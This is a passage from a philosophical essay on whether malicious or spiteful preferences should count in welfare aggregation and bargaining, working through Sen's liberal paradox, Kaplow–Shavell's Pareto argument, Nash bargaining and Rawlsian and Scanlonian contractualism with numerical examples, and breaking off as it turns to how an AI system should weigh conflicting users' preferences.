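He gives the example of Sally, who wants pleasure for herself, and Bob, who mostly wants pleasure for Sally. An altruist can give each of them five units of pleasure, or give nine units to Sally and none to Bob. To make the example definite, suppose that Bob cares twice as much about a unit of Sally's pleasure as about a unit of his own.

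| | Total pleasure | Sally's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each | 10 | 5 | 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 |
| Nine units to Sally | 9 | 9 | 0 + 2 × 9 = 18 |

An altruist who counts welfare and identifies it with pleasure will give them five units each. Sally and Bob will both be angry, and would stay angry however long they reflected. Only the altruist prefers what she did. Carlsmith says something similar about himself. Suppose you want to do him a favour, and can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia. He asks for the better chance of utopia, even if he will never see it, and would resent the cruise.

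Sobel defends a version of the obvious remedy, which is to give people whatever they would want after full reflection. He asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Many people would choose the forest without thinking that it would make their own lives go better, so a theory that counts only their well-being leaves out much of what matters to them. He proposes that each informed person should decide which of her concerns count on her behalf, provided she understands how her share of the weight will combine with everyone else's. Bob could then use his share to support Sally's pleasure. But Sobel's reason for letting Bob choose seems to apply equally to a well-informed sadist who would use his share to support someone's pain.

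Carlsmith is more drawn to this generosity than most philosophers are. He imagines a man who longs for the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, but who will never find out whether it is. Carlsmith would gladly add a ball. He also doesn't look down on a man who would rather count blades of grass than write great novels, since an alien might find many human pursuits just as silly. A realist can more easily call such preferences worthless and give the man something better. But counting every preference would include preferences for paperclips, random goals and suffering in the desert, and Carlsmith refuses to go that far. So an altruist imposes her own will if she restricts which preferences count, but if she doesn't, she may have to spend her life serving aims she finds pointless or horrifying.

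Including every preference may be impossible. Suppose a man wants his own life to go badly, and a life goes well to the extent that its owner's preferences are satisfied. If his life goes badly enough to satisfy this preference, satisfying it may make his life go well, which would frustrate the preference. Carlsmith gives this problem little weight. He compares it to the paradox of the person who says "I am lying", which nobody takes as a reason to stop caring about truth.

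Carlsmith chooses to impose his will to some extent. He compares himself to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across America. He offers anyone who wants it help towards the kind of life he hopes others can have. He would also accommodate much of what people actually ask for. If Billy wants an Xbox and his grandmother would rather give him a guide to wildflowers, Carlsmith favours the Xbox. But he won't help to make someone suffer, however many agents want it, and he doesn't claim that his values are objectively correct.

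The dilemma seems less serious for sadism than for Sally and Bob. When the altruist overrules Sally and Bob, nobody else is on her side. When she refuses the spectators, she is doing what the victim wants, and if she gave way she would be helping them impose their will on him. She has to take a side either way. Adding up satisfaction means siding with whoever has more satisfaction at stake, and she needs a reason to think that this is the right side. Carlsmith's argument shows that excluding a preference expresses someone's values, but not that those values are arbitrary or that counting every preference would express none.

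### What to say to the sadist

Suppose a spectator knows all the facts, feels no shame, and asks why his enjoyment shouldn't count. A third party who believes only in correcting mistakes has no grounds to exclude his preference if he understands what he wants. To exclude it, she needs some other reason, such as goodwill.

A realist can tell the spectator that he is wrong to want the stranger humiliated, and that he would be wrong even if everyone agreed with him. But if she has shown only that suffering is bad, she has a reason to count the victim's pain, which the utilitarian already counts. She could also think that all enjoyment is good, including the spectator's, and add the two up. To exclude his enjoyment, she must also claim that delight in another person's suffering has no value.

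Korsgaard would tell the spectator that he is contradicting himself, because he expects others to treat his own objections as reasons. This argument is strong if he does expect that. If he replies that he wants people to leave him alone but doesn't think they have any reason to, she has to show that he can't mean it.

A subjectivist can look for something else the cruel man cares about that his cruelty damages. If there is nothing, she must give up the claim that he has overlooked a reason of his own. She can still refuse to help him, protect the victim, and say in Gibbard's sense that he ought to stop. She can do all of this without adding up satisfaction, and so can the realist and Korsgaard.

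## Rights and unanimous preferences

A third party who wants to protect the victim from the ten spectators can give him a right against public humiliation and still count everyone's preferences in full when she ranks the remaining options. Such a right is one of Goodin's output filters, and it means she doesn't have to separate malicious preferences from innocent ones.

Nozick took this view of rights. In a passage Chang quotes, he writes that people's exercise of their rights "fixes some features of the world", and that a ranking of outcomes by social welfare can guide only the remaining choices. Kaplow and Shavell see rights as rules for officials who can't be trusted to pursue social welfare. Chang objects that officials who faithfully maximise a total that includes malice are also dangerous. An official who correctly added up the spectators' enjoyment would order the humiliation, so the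 victim needs his right even against honest officials.

Respecting rights and excluding preferences can each protect one person against everyone else, but either can also lead the third party to reject an outcome that everyone prefers, including the person she meant to protect.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

The quarrel over a book that Sen and Williams describe goes back to Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude will read it, or Lewd will, or nobody will. They rank the outcomes like this:

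- Prude: nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it.

Prude doesn't want to read the book, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him even more. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's shock even more. Suppose each has the right to decide whether he himself reads it, and the third party also accepts the weak Pareto principle.

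In the first step, we compare Lewd reading the book with nobody reading it. These outcomes differ only in whether Lewd reads it, so his preference decides which is better. He prefers to read it, so Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it.

The second step is to compare nobody reading the book with Prude reading it. These outcomes differ only in whether Prude reads it, and he would rather not, so it is better that nobody does.

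Step 3. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is the better outcome.

Put together, these give

Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads.

Whichever outcome the third party picks, another ranks above it. Sen proved that any rule will sometimes produce such a cycle if it gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each, follows the weak Pareto principle, and has to work for every possible set of preferences.

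D. K. Osborne answered that rights and the Pareto principle can't conflict, because rights matter only when people disagree and the Pareto principle applies only when they agree. Sen replied that this is a mistake in logic. The two principles never rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite ways, but their rankings of different pairs together form the cycle.

Nobody has added up satisfaction here, and the third party neither knows nor has compared how strong the two men's preferences are. If she lets rights prevail over the Pareto principle, Lewd reads the book even though both men would prefer that Prude read it. She reaches the same result if she excludes each man's preference about what the other reads, since Lewd wants to read the book himself and Prude doesn't.

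### Two neighbours and a hedge

The same thing can happen when the third party adds up satisfaction and excludes spite. Ann and Bob are neighbours who detest each other, and the council has offered to plant a tall hedge on their boundary. With the hedge (outcome x), each gets 4 units of satisfaction from a shady garden. Without it (outcome y), each gets 5 from a sunny one. But each also enjoys the other's loss of sunlight, which adds 2 in x. Each therefore has a utility of 4 + 2 = 6 in x and 5 in y, so both want the hedge.

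If the third party excludes Ann's and Bob's spite, she counts 4 + 4 = 8 for planting the hedge and 5 + 5 = 10 for not planting it, so she refuses to plant it. She can't say that she is protecting Bob from Ann, because Bob is asking for the hedge too.

She could instead apply the Pareto principle to the edited preferences, as she would have to if she relied on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Ann and Bob would then each rank a garden worth 5 above one worth 4, and Chang notes that defining the principle this way removes the conflict. But the principle was attractive because it was based on what people actually prefer, and Ann and Bob both prefer the hedge.

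The hedge also gives someone who never adds up satisfaction a reason to consider excluding preferences. A third party who follows only the Pareto principle doesn't have to side with the ten spectators, because the victim objects. But nobody objects to the hedge, so she has to call it an improvement, even though its only benefit is that two people enjoy each other's loss. If she thinks that verdict is wrong, she must either exclude their spite or find another reason to disregard their agreement.

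### Why the conflict is general

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that non-welfarists can't avoid cases like the hedge. If a standard gives weight to anything besides people's utilities, it must sometimes rank an outcome above one that everyone prefers. A standard that excludes spite gives weight to why people want something, and one that includes rights gives weight to whose life is at stake. They make the same objection to principles of deserved punishment and of compensation for wrongs.

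The earlier choice between taxing a man and humiliating him illustrates the proof. Suppose the ten people who gain from the tax are also the spectators, so that either way the man's utility is −8 and each spectator's is 1. A third party who excludes cruel enjoyment ranks the tax higher, because her total is 10 − 8 = 2 for the tax and −8 for the humiliation.

Suppose that if the humiliation goes ahead, the victim and the ten spectators each also get a cup of tea worth 0.01. With cruelty excluded, the total for the humiliation rises to −8 + 11 × 0.01 = −7.89, still far below the tax's total of 2. But the victim now has −7.99 instead of the −8 he would have under the tax, and each spectator has 1.01 instead of 1. All eleven therefore prefer the humiliation with tea to the tax, yet she still ranks the tax higher, which violates even the weak Pareto principle.

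The general argument takes two outcomes that a non-welfarist ranks differently even though each person gets the same utility from both. If we improve the lower-ranked outcome very slightly for everybody, it still ranks lower, although everyone now prefers it. For it to stay lower, the argument needs a continuity condition, which is that there is at least one good, such as tea, of which a small enough extra amount makes only a small difference to how good the outcome is overall.

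Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should give fairness no weight, even where people disagree. They grant that few real policies are better or worse for everybody, but they think this doesn't matter because the principle also "renders inadmissible certain criteria for assessing policy".

### Letting people waive their rights

In 1974 Gibbard proposed that Prude and Lewd be free to trade their rights. Prude knows that if he insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, and he dislikes that more than reading the book himself. Lewd would gladly give up the book to have Prude read it. They can sign a contract in which Prude promises to read it and Lewd promises not to. The right to make contracts is an important liberal right, so a liberal who forbade this contract would need to justify doing so.

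Chang extends Gibbard's idea to the exclusion of preferences. Everyone has a claim to the outcome that is best when hostile preferences don't count, but people may exchange it for another if they all agree. In the simplest version, the third party proceeds like this:

1. Rank the options with hostile preferences excluded, and take the best.
2. If there are options that everyone prefers to it, set aside all the others.
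3. Choose the best of those by the same standard, and repeat until there is nothing that everyone would prefer.

To see how this differs from counting everything, suppose the council could also plant the hedge inside Bob's garden. Ann would keep her sunlight, and Bob's garden would be worth only 2 to him. If Ann gains 2 for every unit that Bob loses, his loss of 3 gives her 6.

| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total if everything counts | Total without spite |
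|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge on the boundary | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Hedge in Bob's garden | 11 | 2 | 13 | 7 |

A third party who counts every preference plants the hedge in Bob's garden, and one who always excludes spite plants none. Someone who follows Chang starts with no hedge and plants one on the boundary, because both neighbours prefer that to having none. She doesn't plant it in Bob's garden, because he would rather have no hedge. Bob therefore can't end up with less than the 5 he would have if spite were excluded because of Ann's spite.

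Chang argues that there is a reason for this besides saving the Pareto principle. The reasons for excluding malicious preferences concern what one person may have to give up to satisfy another's ill will. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, for whom excluding an antisocial preference means that it gives its owner no claim on other people, though satisfying it may still benefit the owner. On this view, exclusion is a rule for settling conflicts, so it doesn't apply when Ann and Bob both want the hedge, because neither is asking the other to sacrifice anything.

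### The price of deferring to unanimity

Chang's solution escapes Kaplow and Shavell's theorem because it violates their continuity condition. In the tax example, the tea makes everyone prefer the humiliation to the tax, so Chang's third party has to prefer it too. If the victim's tea were cold and made him 0.01 worse off, he would prefer the tax, and the third party would have to choose it. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, complain that the smallest cost saving can therefore outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answers that the saving never outweighs fairness, because it matters only when everyone has agreed to waive the fair outcome.

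He also points out, correctly, that a utilitarian can change her mind over a couple of pennies, but she does so only when the two options were already almost equally good. In the tax example, by contrast, adding a cup of tea moves the humiliation from far worse than the tax to better than it. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much we think agreement matters. If what matters is whether anybody has a complaint, it isn't surprising that the ranking changes sharply when the last person stops complaining. Other respectable theories have similar jumps. One that puts the worst-off person first, and considers the next worst-off only to break ties, also violates the condition.

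Letting Prude give up his right also violates independence, the requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on information about those two. Suppose that no edition of the book exists in a language that Lewd can read. Then the only possibilities are that Prude reads it or that nobody does, and Prude's right ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Now Lewd finds a dictionary and could translate the book. To stop him, Prude gives up his right, so Prude reading it now ranks above nobody reading it, although nothing about either outcome has changed.

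Kaplow and Shavell call such reversals "absurd". They add that finding out what is possible can take considerable resources, and that people may spend money to change it. Lewd might study a language just so that he can threaten Prude with reading the book. Chang replies that if Lewd can credibly threaten to learn the language, it is already possible, in the relevant sense, for him to read the book, so the two can make their deal without the lessons. This avoids the waste, but it means that Prude's right protects him less the more ways Lewd has of annoying him.

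Chang explains that the theorem needs independence as well as continuity. A standard could treat two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and still use information about motives to decide what people are entitled to. Without independence, that standard isn't welfarist. So Kaplow and Shavell have shown at most that a standard that has to work for all possible preferences can't combine the Pareto principle, continuity, independence and a concern for anything besides utilities. They give up the concern for anything else, Chang gives up continuity and independence, and Sen denies that the Pareto principle holds in every case.

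Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the continuity condition is a problem and rebuilds the theorem on a weaker condition called proximity preservation, which is meant to prevent small errors from becoming large ones. This is a better reason than mathematical convenience, and Chang's solution does seem vulnerable to small errors. If the council slightly misjudges how much Bob enjoys Ann's loss, it may plant a hedge that he doesn't want. But Chang's answer to an earlier defence of continuity also applies here. The danger of error is a reason to be careful in applying a standard, but it doesn't determine which outcome would be better if we knew everything.

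Chang also expects the third party to make these exceptions very rarely. Among millions of people, somebody will nearly always prefer the fair outcome, perhaps just because it is fair. One such person is enough to break the unanimity and remove the conflict that Kaplow and Shavell describe, since they count moral preferences along with all the others. In practice, the third party would usually exclude only hostile preferences.

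But this also lets a bystander block Ann and Bob's agreement. Suppose Cat, who lives down the street, thinks people shouldn't make deals out of malice. Her objection is a preference about other people's affairs, and it would be odd to let it block the deal while excluding such preferences elsewhere. Chang considers allowing a deal if everyone who loses by it in his or her own life still wants it, and if it raises total satisfaction with every preference counted. If Cat would lose 0.5, the total with the boundary hedge is 11.5, which is still more than 10, and the council plants it. If five neighbours felt as she does, the total would be 9.5 and the council wouldn't plant it. The number of bystanders matters again, but they can only stop a deal, not make Bob accept a loss in his own life that he doesn't agree to.

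### Whether agreement based on spite deserves deference

Sen prefers to question the Pareto principle. He grants that there is something central in the idea that a community shouldn't reject what all its members want, but denies that we can apply the idea without asking why they want it. He objects that Gibbard's solution always gives up the right based on a man's wishes about his own life when those wishes clash with his wish to meddle. Chang replies that the wish to meddle prevails only because the man himself ranks it higher. Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd read it, and overruling him to protect him is paternalism.

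Sen also suggests that Lewd might refuse to sign the contract because he believes that people should mind their own business, even though he would be happier if Prude read the book. If utility means happiness, as Sen assumes here, the Pareto principle still favours the contract and still conflicts with liberal values. Chang sees no force in a principle that imposes a benefit on someone who, all things considered, would rather not have it. For a preference utilitarian, Chang is surely right, because the two men don't unanimously prefer a contract that Lewd turns down.

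Cases where people do accept the deal are harder to judge. The American judge Richard Posner favours a system of rights in which a sadist would have to buy his victims' consent at whatever price they ask. Suppose, in the earlier case of a single spectator who pays his victim, that watching is worth 10 to the spectator and the fee is worth 9 to each man. The spectator gains 10 − 9 = 1, and the victim gains 9 − 8 = 1. If we exclude the spectator's enjoyment of cruelty but still count his loss of the fee, the total is −9 + 1 = −8.

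Many people will want to know why the victim needs the money. Chang's third party can take this into account, because the victim is entitled to the best outcome with hostile preferences excluded, rather than to his present circumstances. In that outcome, the rich may already have paid for whatever he needs, and he may no longer want to sell. If he is comfortable and well informed and still wants the fee, it is much harder to say that the bargain wrongs him.

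But we can respect a bargain without thinking that its result is better. Sen sees no reason why people shouldn't generally be free to exchange such rights, so he can let Ann and Bob have their hedge and still deny that it is an improvement. Kaplow and Shavell would object that a third party who denies this is putting an abstract rule before the people it was meant to serve. Their objection is strong when everybody wants something for the sake of their own lives, but it is weaker here because the hedge makes both gardens worse and each neighbour gets only the other's loss in return.

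A third party who acts from goodwill has no reason to help Ann spoil Bob's garden, or to help Bob spoil Ann's, and it isn't clear how Ann and Bob's agreement could create one. The agreement does give the third party a reason not to interfere, since the gardens belong to Ann and Bob. The third party can decline to plant the hedge and leave them free to plant it themselves.

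## Settling conflicts without adding up satisfaction

If the council leaves the hedge to Ann and Bob, they will have to bargain over it, and neither will accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal. A third party can settle other conflicts by asking what the agents could agree on, given what each would get without a deal. Contractualists also look for terms that people could agree on, but they don't let anyone get better terms by being able to hold out longer. Neither approach adds one person's satisfaction to another's, so we can use both to test whether excluding a preference makes sense when we don't add up satisfaction.

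### Multiplying gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash described a two-person bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that the agents can reach by cooperating, including by lottery, and by the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. He wanted a rule for choosing an outcome that would meet four conditions:

1. Efficiency: no other available outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the other.
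2. Symmetry: if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of an agent's utility doesn't change which outcome the rule chooses.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the rule didn't choose become unavailable, and the disagreement point stays the same, the choice doesn't change.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. If the agents get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the rule considers the outcomes that give neither of them less than this, and chooses the one with the largest value of

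(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two agents can have utilities of (10, 1) or (5, 5), and will get (0, 0) if they disagree.

| | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| First option, second agent's utility × 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Second option, second agent's utility × 10 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 250 |

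As with the friends' holidays, multiplying one agent's utilities by ten changes which option has the larger sum. The second option has the larger product either way, because the change multiplies every product by ten and so preserves their order. Nash's rule therefore needs no interpersonal comparison. If the agents can use a lottery, they can achieve a slightly larger product than (5, 5) gives. A lottery that yields the first option with probability p is worth 5 + 5p to one agent and 5 − 4p to the other, and the product is largest, at about 25.3, when p is 1/8.

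The proof relies on such lotteries. We can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each agent a gain of exactly 1 over the disagreement point. No other outcome can offer gains that total more than 2, because mixing a small enough chance of it with the first outcome would then raise the product above 1. In a larger problem where the agents could divide a total gain of 2 however they liked, their positions would be interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each would gain 1. The real problem includes that same outcome and has fewer alternatives, so by the fourth condition each agent still gains 1. By the third condition, changing the units doesn't affect which outcome is selected.

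The fourth condition is controversial. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with the requirement that an agent shouldn't lose when new options only improve what she can get. Their rule gives both agents the same proportion of their largest possible gain. In the example those gains are 10 and 5, so the rule gives the first option about a 38% chance, and each agent gets about 69% of their largest possible gain. As with range normalisation, the choice depends on each agent's best option even if the rule would never select it. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) accepts some of this dependence, on the grounds that a change in the options can shift bargaining power. It requires consistent choices only when each agent's maximum achievable utility is the same in the old and new problems.

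Mariotti keeps Nash's rule but derives it from a principle of distributive justice instead of the fourth condition. On this principle, one outcome is better than another if it gives nobody less and somebody more, or would if the agents swapped utilities. In the example, scale invariance allows us to triple the second agent's utilities, which makes the options (10, 3) and (5, 15). Swapping the second pair gives (15, 5), which is better for both agents than (10, 3), so we reject the first option. No choice of units would let us reject the second option in the same way. This makes the product look fair as well as consistent. But swapping two people's utilities only makes sense if their scales are comparable, and scale invariance treats every pair of scales as equally good.

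### What each side gets without a deal

A rule that ignores how much people care can still depend on how well they could do alone. Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree how to divide it, and each person's utility equals the money they get. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's rule gives them £50 each. If one could get £40 elsewhere, it gives her £70, because the product of their gains, (x − 40) × (100 − x), is largest when her share, x, is 70.

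Being in need also weakens a person's position. Suppose neither person gets anything if they fail to agree, but one is poor, and his utility is the square root of the money he gets, so the first few pounds matter most to him. Nash's rule maximises the product √x × (100 − x), which gives him about £33. He gets less because he would rather have a small amount for certain than gamble on a larger one. Pivato points out that other bargaining rules compare people's utilities, and that some of them satisfy conditions we might want. Refusing to compare people's utilities therefore doesn't guarantee an attractive result.

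Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a principle of justice. The people who choose principles in his theory can't threaten to hold out for favourable ones, because they don't know their places in society and so can't tell which principles would favour them. A mediator in a trade dispute who only wants a deal that both sides will keep still has good reason to take their threats into account, since a side that can do better alone may leave. But this doesn't show that the stronger side deserves more.

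The outcome for the spectators and the stranger they want to humiliate depends almost entirely on the choice of disagreement point. If nothing happens without everyone's consent, the stranger will refuse to go from 0 to −8, however many spectators there are. But if they will humiliate him unless he makes a deal, he has to offer them something to leave him alone.

Suppose there are seven spectators, and payments transfer satisfaction from the victim to them one for one. Calling off the humiliation deprives them of 7 in total and spares him a loss of 8, so a deal creates a gain of 1. Nash's rule, extended to eight people, divides this gain equally. The victim pays each spectator 1.125 and ends up at −7.875, hardly better than −8. With ten spectators, he would have to pay at least 10 to avoid a loss of 8, so there is no deal and the humiliation goes ahead.

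The third party can insist on the first disagreement point because the man has a right not to be humiliated. But then the right protects him, and bargaining settles only what is left. Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies problems with no given disagreement outcome. His rule chooses an outcome and a reference point together to maximize the product of the agents' gains from the reference point to the outcome. The third party then doesn't have to decide what would happen without a deal, but the rule can give weight to disasters that nobody would bring about. If we add an option of (−10, −10) to the earlier example, it becomes the reference point, and the chance of (10, 1) rises from 1/8 to 3/8.

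### The separateness of persons

A woman who spends an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache accepts a loss for a larger gain, and both are hers. Rawls thinks utilitarians extend this kind of choice from one person to a whole society. They imagine a perfectly sympathetic observer who experiences everyone's desires as her own, combines them into one system, and satisfies as much of it as she can. But the humiliated man gets nothing from the enjoyment of the ten people watching him. Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

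Rawls grants that this is only the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism, and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't need such an observer. Utilitarians can also reply that almost everyone thinks one person should sometimes lose so that another can gain more, as when someone gives up $5 for a child's mosquito net. Rawls permits inequalities in wealth only if they benefit the worst off, so he would let a rich man have less than he might have had under other rules. The separateness of persons therefore can't be a reason never to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. It does suggest that we owe the loser a reason he could accept, and he may not accept a higher total as a reason.

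### Strong desires and strong claims

To compare one person's loss with another's, we need a measure of how serious each loss is. A preference utilitarian uses the strength of the person's preference. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argues that this measure conflicts with our intuitions about which claims are urgent. Suppose a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would burden them equally. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him. So Scanlon gives the man's preference less weight than its strength would suggest, but doesn't exclude it.

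The blogger Bruenig, who quotes the passage, thinks the argument is "very wrong". One problem is that the man may sell any food we give him and buy stone with the money. If we stop him from selling it, we are insisting on giving him what he wants less. Scanlon's view seems more plausible as a limit on what other people have to provide. Once the man has his share, he can spend it on the monument, but a hungry neighbour shouldn't get a smaller share because of the man's strong religious feelings.

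Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using such an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If we call hunger urgent because we already think that others should relieve it, its urgency can't show that they should. He describes a possible answer in a passage that Rawls quotes in an essay in Sen and Williams. People might construct a standard of urgency for use in moral argument, and its merit would be that people with different preferences could all accept it.

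Rawls proposes a standard of this kind in the same essay. He compares people's shares of what he calls primary goods: basic liberties, free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Citizens need these things whatever else they want. Rawls imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. They are equally well off by his standard if they have the same income. He thinks that people can adjust their tastes to the income they expect, and that it would be unfair to take money from those who have done so to help those who haven't.

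This works better for a taste for wine than for illness. Rawls sets aside people with special medical needs, and admits that if nobody can find a way to provide for even normal medical needs, he may have to abandon the idea of primary goods. Some tastes are also hard to change. A man who has lived by the sea all his life may be miserable in the cheap inland flat that his neighbours like, though not because he failed to plan ahead.

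### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

In another essay in Sen and Williams, Scanlon describes the contractualism he is best known for, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. "Unforced" rules out pressure from a weak bargaining position as well as coercion. Adams (2001) notes that Scanlon is particularly careful to distinguish what is reasonable from what is strategically rational. It may be rational for the victim to pay his tormentors 7.875 to leave him alone, but he could reasonably reject any rule that put him in that position.

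Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, not what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept a severe hardship for the good of others. But it might also be reasonable to refuse it, and a rule that relies on their generosity is still open to objection.

To apply the test, the third party compares objections one person at a time. The victim loses 8 under a rule that permits the humiliation, and each spectator loses 1 under a rule that forbids it. No spectator's objection is as strong as the victim's, and spectators can't combine their objections into a larger one, so the test protects him even if there are a million spectators. The third party still needs an interpersonal comparison to judge that his 8 is more than a spectator's 1.

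Scanlon also uses the test against Harsanyi's impartial observer. Suppose one set of rules gives ten people 10 units each and an eleventh person nothing, while another gives all eleven people 9. Average utility is about 9.1 under the first set and 9 under the second, so a self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would pick the first. But the eleventh person can object that the first set leaves him 9 units worse off than the second, while the second would leave each of the others only 1 unit worse off than the first. Scanlon thinks Harsanyi has replaced the question of what everyone could accept with the question of what a single self-interested chooser would pick. He finds the same mistake in Rawls, though he thinks most of Rawls's arguments work at least as well if we read them as objections the losers could make.

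The test doesn't always favour the person who is worst off. If a change would help him slightly but impose a large loss on somebody else, the other person could reasonably reject it. This seems sensible, but it depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Scanlon acknowledges that he describes reasonableness without explaining it in terms of anything simpler.

### When numbers seem to matter

Utilitarians can reply that comparing people one at a time ignores numbers even when they seem to matter. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one person on one rock or five people on another before the tide covers both. Each of the six will die if left behind, so none of the five has a stronger objection to being left than the one. Most people think the boat should go to the five. In the 1982 essay, Scanlon leaves open how such considerations enter contractualist argument, saying only that the question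 is too large to discuss there.

A contractualist might use numbers to break ties. With one person on each rock, their claims would balance. When a second person is stranded on one of them, she can object to any rule under which her presence makes no difference. This explains why the boat should go to the five, but it doesn't help when the individual claims are slightly unequal. If a doctor can spare one patient a loss of 8 or a thousand patients a loss of 7 each, comparing the losses one at a time still favours the single patient.

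She could instead let smaller claims add up only when they are close enough in size to the largest one. Many losses of 7 could then outweigh a loss of 8, but no number of losses of 1 could. This makes her ranking circular. A thousand losses of 7 are worse than one loss of 8, a million losses of 6 are worse than the thousand losses of 7, and so on until some enormous number of losses of 1 is worst of all. Yet she also holds that the single loss of 8 is worse than those small losses. Someone who adds up all losses avoids the circle by accepting that enough small losses outweigh a large one, but for the same reason can't protect the victim from a large television audience.

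Risk raises a related problem. Suppose delivery vans save each of a million residents some trouble and kill one of them every year. If we compare the dead resident's loss with the inconvenience a ban would cause any one of the others, we have to ban the vans. To avoid this, a contractualist can look at each person's prospects beforehand, when everyone has a tiny risk of death and a nearly certain benefit.

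But suppose the eleven people draw lots to decide which of them the other ten will humiliate. Before the draw, each expects to gain, as Harsanyi's observer did, so none has a complaint about the rule. A contractualist who permits the vans and forbids this lottery needs to explain the difference. She could say that people can live without public humiliation but not without risk. It seems more natural to say that the enjoyment of someone's humiliation, unlike the convenience of deliveries, is not a good reason to impose even a small risk, but then she would be excluding the preference for humiliating someone.

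### Whether excluding a preference requires a sum

We can have reason to exclude a preference even if we don't add up satisfaction, because a cruel preference can also prevail under other rules. If a single sadist would gain 9 from humiliating a man who would lose 8, the sadist has the stronger claim when we compare claims only by strength. Hare thought that such people hardly ever exist. Scanlon doesn't have to accept that the sadist's claim prevails, because he distinguishes what a person may rationally want from the "morally legitimate interests" that others have to weigh. He also thinks we could reasonably reject any principle that allowed people to kill for pleasure.

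A rule that favours the worst-off person has the same weakness if it measures how people fare by their satisfaction. Such a rule protected the victim from the ten spectators when all eleven people started at 0. But suppose a miserable man is at −10 and a stranger is at 0. Watching the stranger's humiliation would raise the man to −9, and the humiliation would lower the stranger to −8. The lowest level would rise from −10 to −9, so the rule favours the humiliation. To avoid this, the third party would have to exclude the man's enjoyment or use a different measure of how he fares.

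Rawls's primary goods don't include satisfaction, and he also holds that interests which require injustice "have no value". When the people in his original position agree to equal liberty, they agree in advance not to press claims that would violate it. In his essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, he adds that a wish to limit someone's basic liberties should carry no weight, however many people share it. He doesn't need a separate theory of malice, because the principle of equal liberty already rules out such wishes.

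The exclusion still matters when liberty takes priority over satisfaction, because it affects what we owe people after we stop them from taking away someone's liberty. They would lose even if their enjoyment had some value, but they might then ask for compensation, as the neighbours of a new airport do. On Rawls's view, they have lost nothing they were entitled to.

Rawls also excludes different preferences than Harsanyi does. He excludes a preference because of what satisfying it would require, not because of the motive behind it. The castaway who imagines his enemies in agony does nobody an injustice, so Rawls has no reason to deny that his pleasure has value. An official who wants to suppress a religion for its followers' own good has no malice, but Rawls would give his wish no weight.

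Rawls does exclude one hostile motive directly. He assumes that his choosers feel no envy, so none of them would accept a loss just to make others lose too. He excludes envy because it tends to make everyone worse off, as it did with Ann and Bob's hedge. He then asks separately whether a society with the principles they choose would make people envious.

People can therefore combine adding and excluding in any of four ways:

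| | Counts every preference | Excludes some preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up satisfaction | Hare, who would satisfy even a Nazi's desire if it outweighed all the suffering it caused | Harsanyi, who removes malice and envy before adding |
| Doesn't add up satisfaction | Nash, whose rule counts every gain over the disagreement point whatever its motive | Rawls, who gives no value to interests that require injustice |

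A mediator who follows Nash also has a reason to consider excluding spite. Suppose Ann and Bob can share £100 if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. Bob's utility is the money he gets, b. Ann's is the money she gets minus half of what Bob gets, or (100 − b) − 0.5b = 100 − 1.5b. Nash's rule maximises the product of their utilities, b × (100 − 1.5b), which is largest when b is about 33, so Ann gets about £67. She gets more than Bob because her spite makes a deal less attractive to her, and the rule makes up for that with money from his share. A third party who added up their utilities would give Ann the whole £100. If the mediator applies Nash's rule but leaves Ann's spite out of her utility, they get £50 each.

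## Whose preferences an AI system should serve

A mediator who talks to Ann may notice that she resents every pound Bob gets, but the designers of an AI system that serves many people have to decide in advance how it will settle conflicts between people they will never meet. The system may then apply their decision to millions of cases before anyone finds a fault in it.

### Which preferences go into the total

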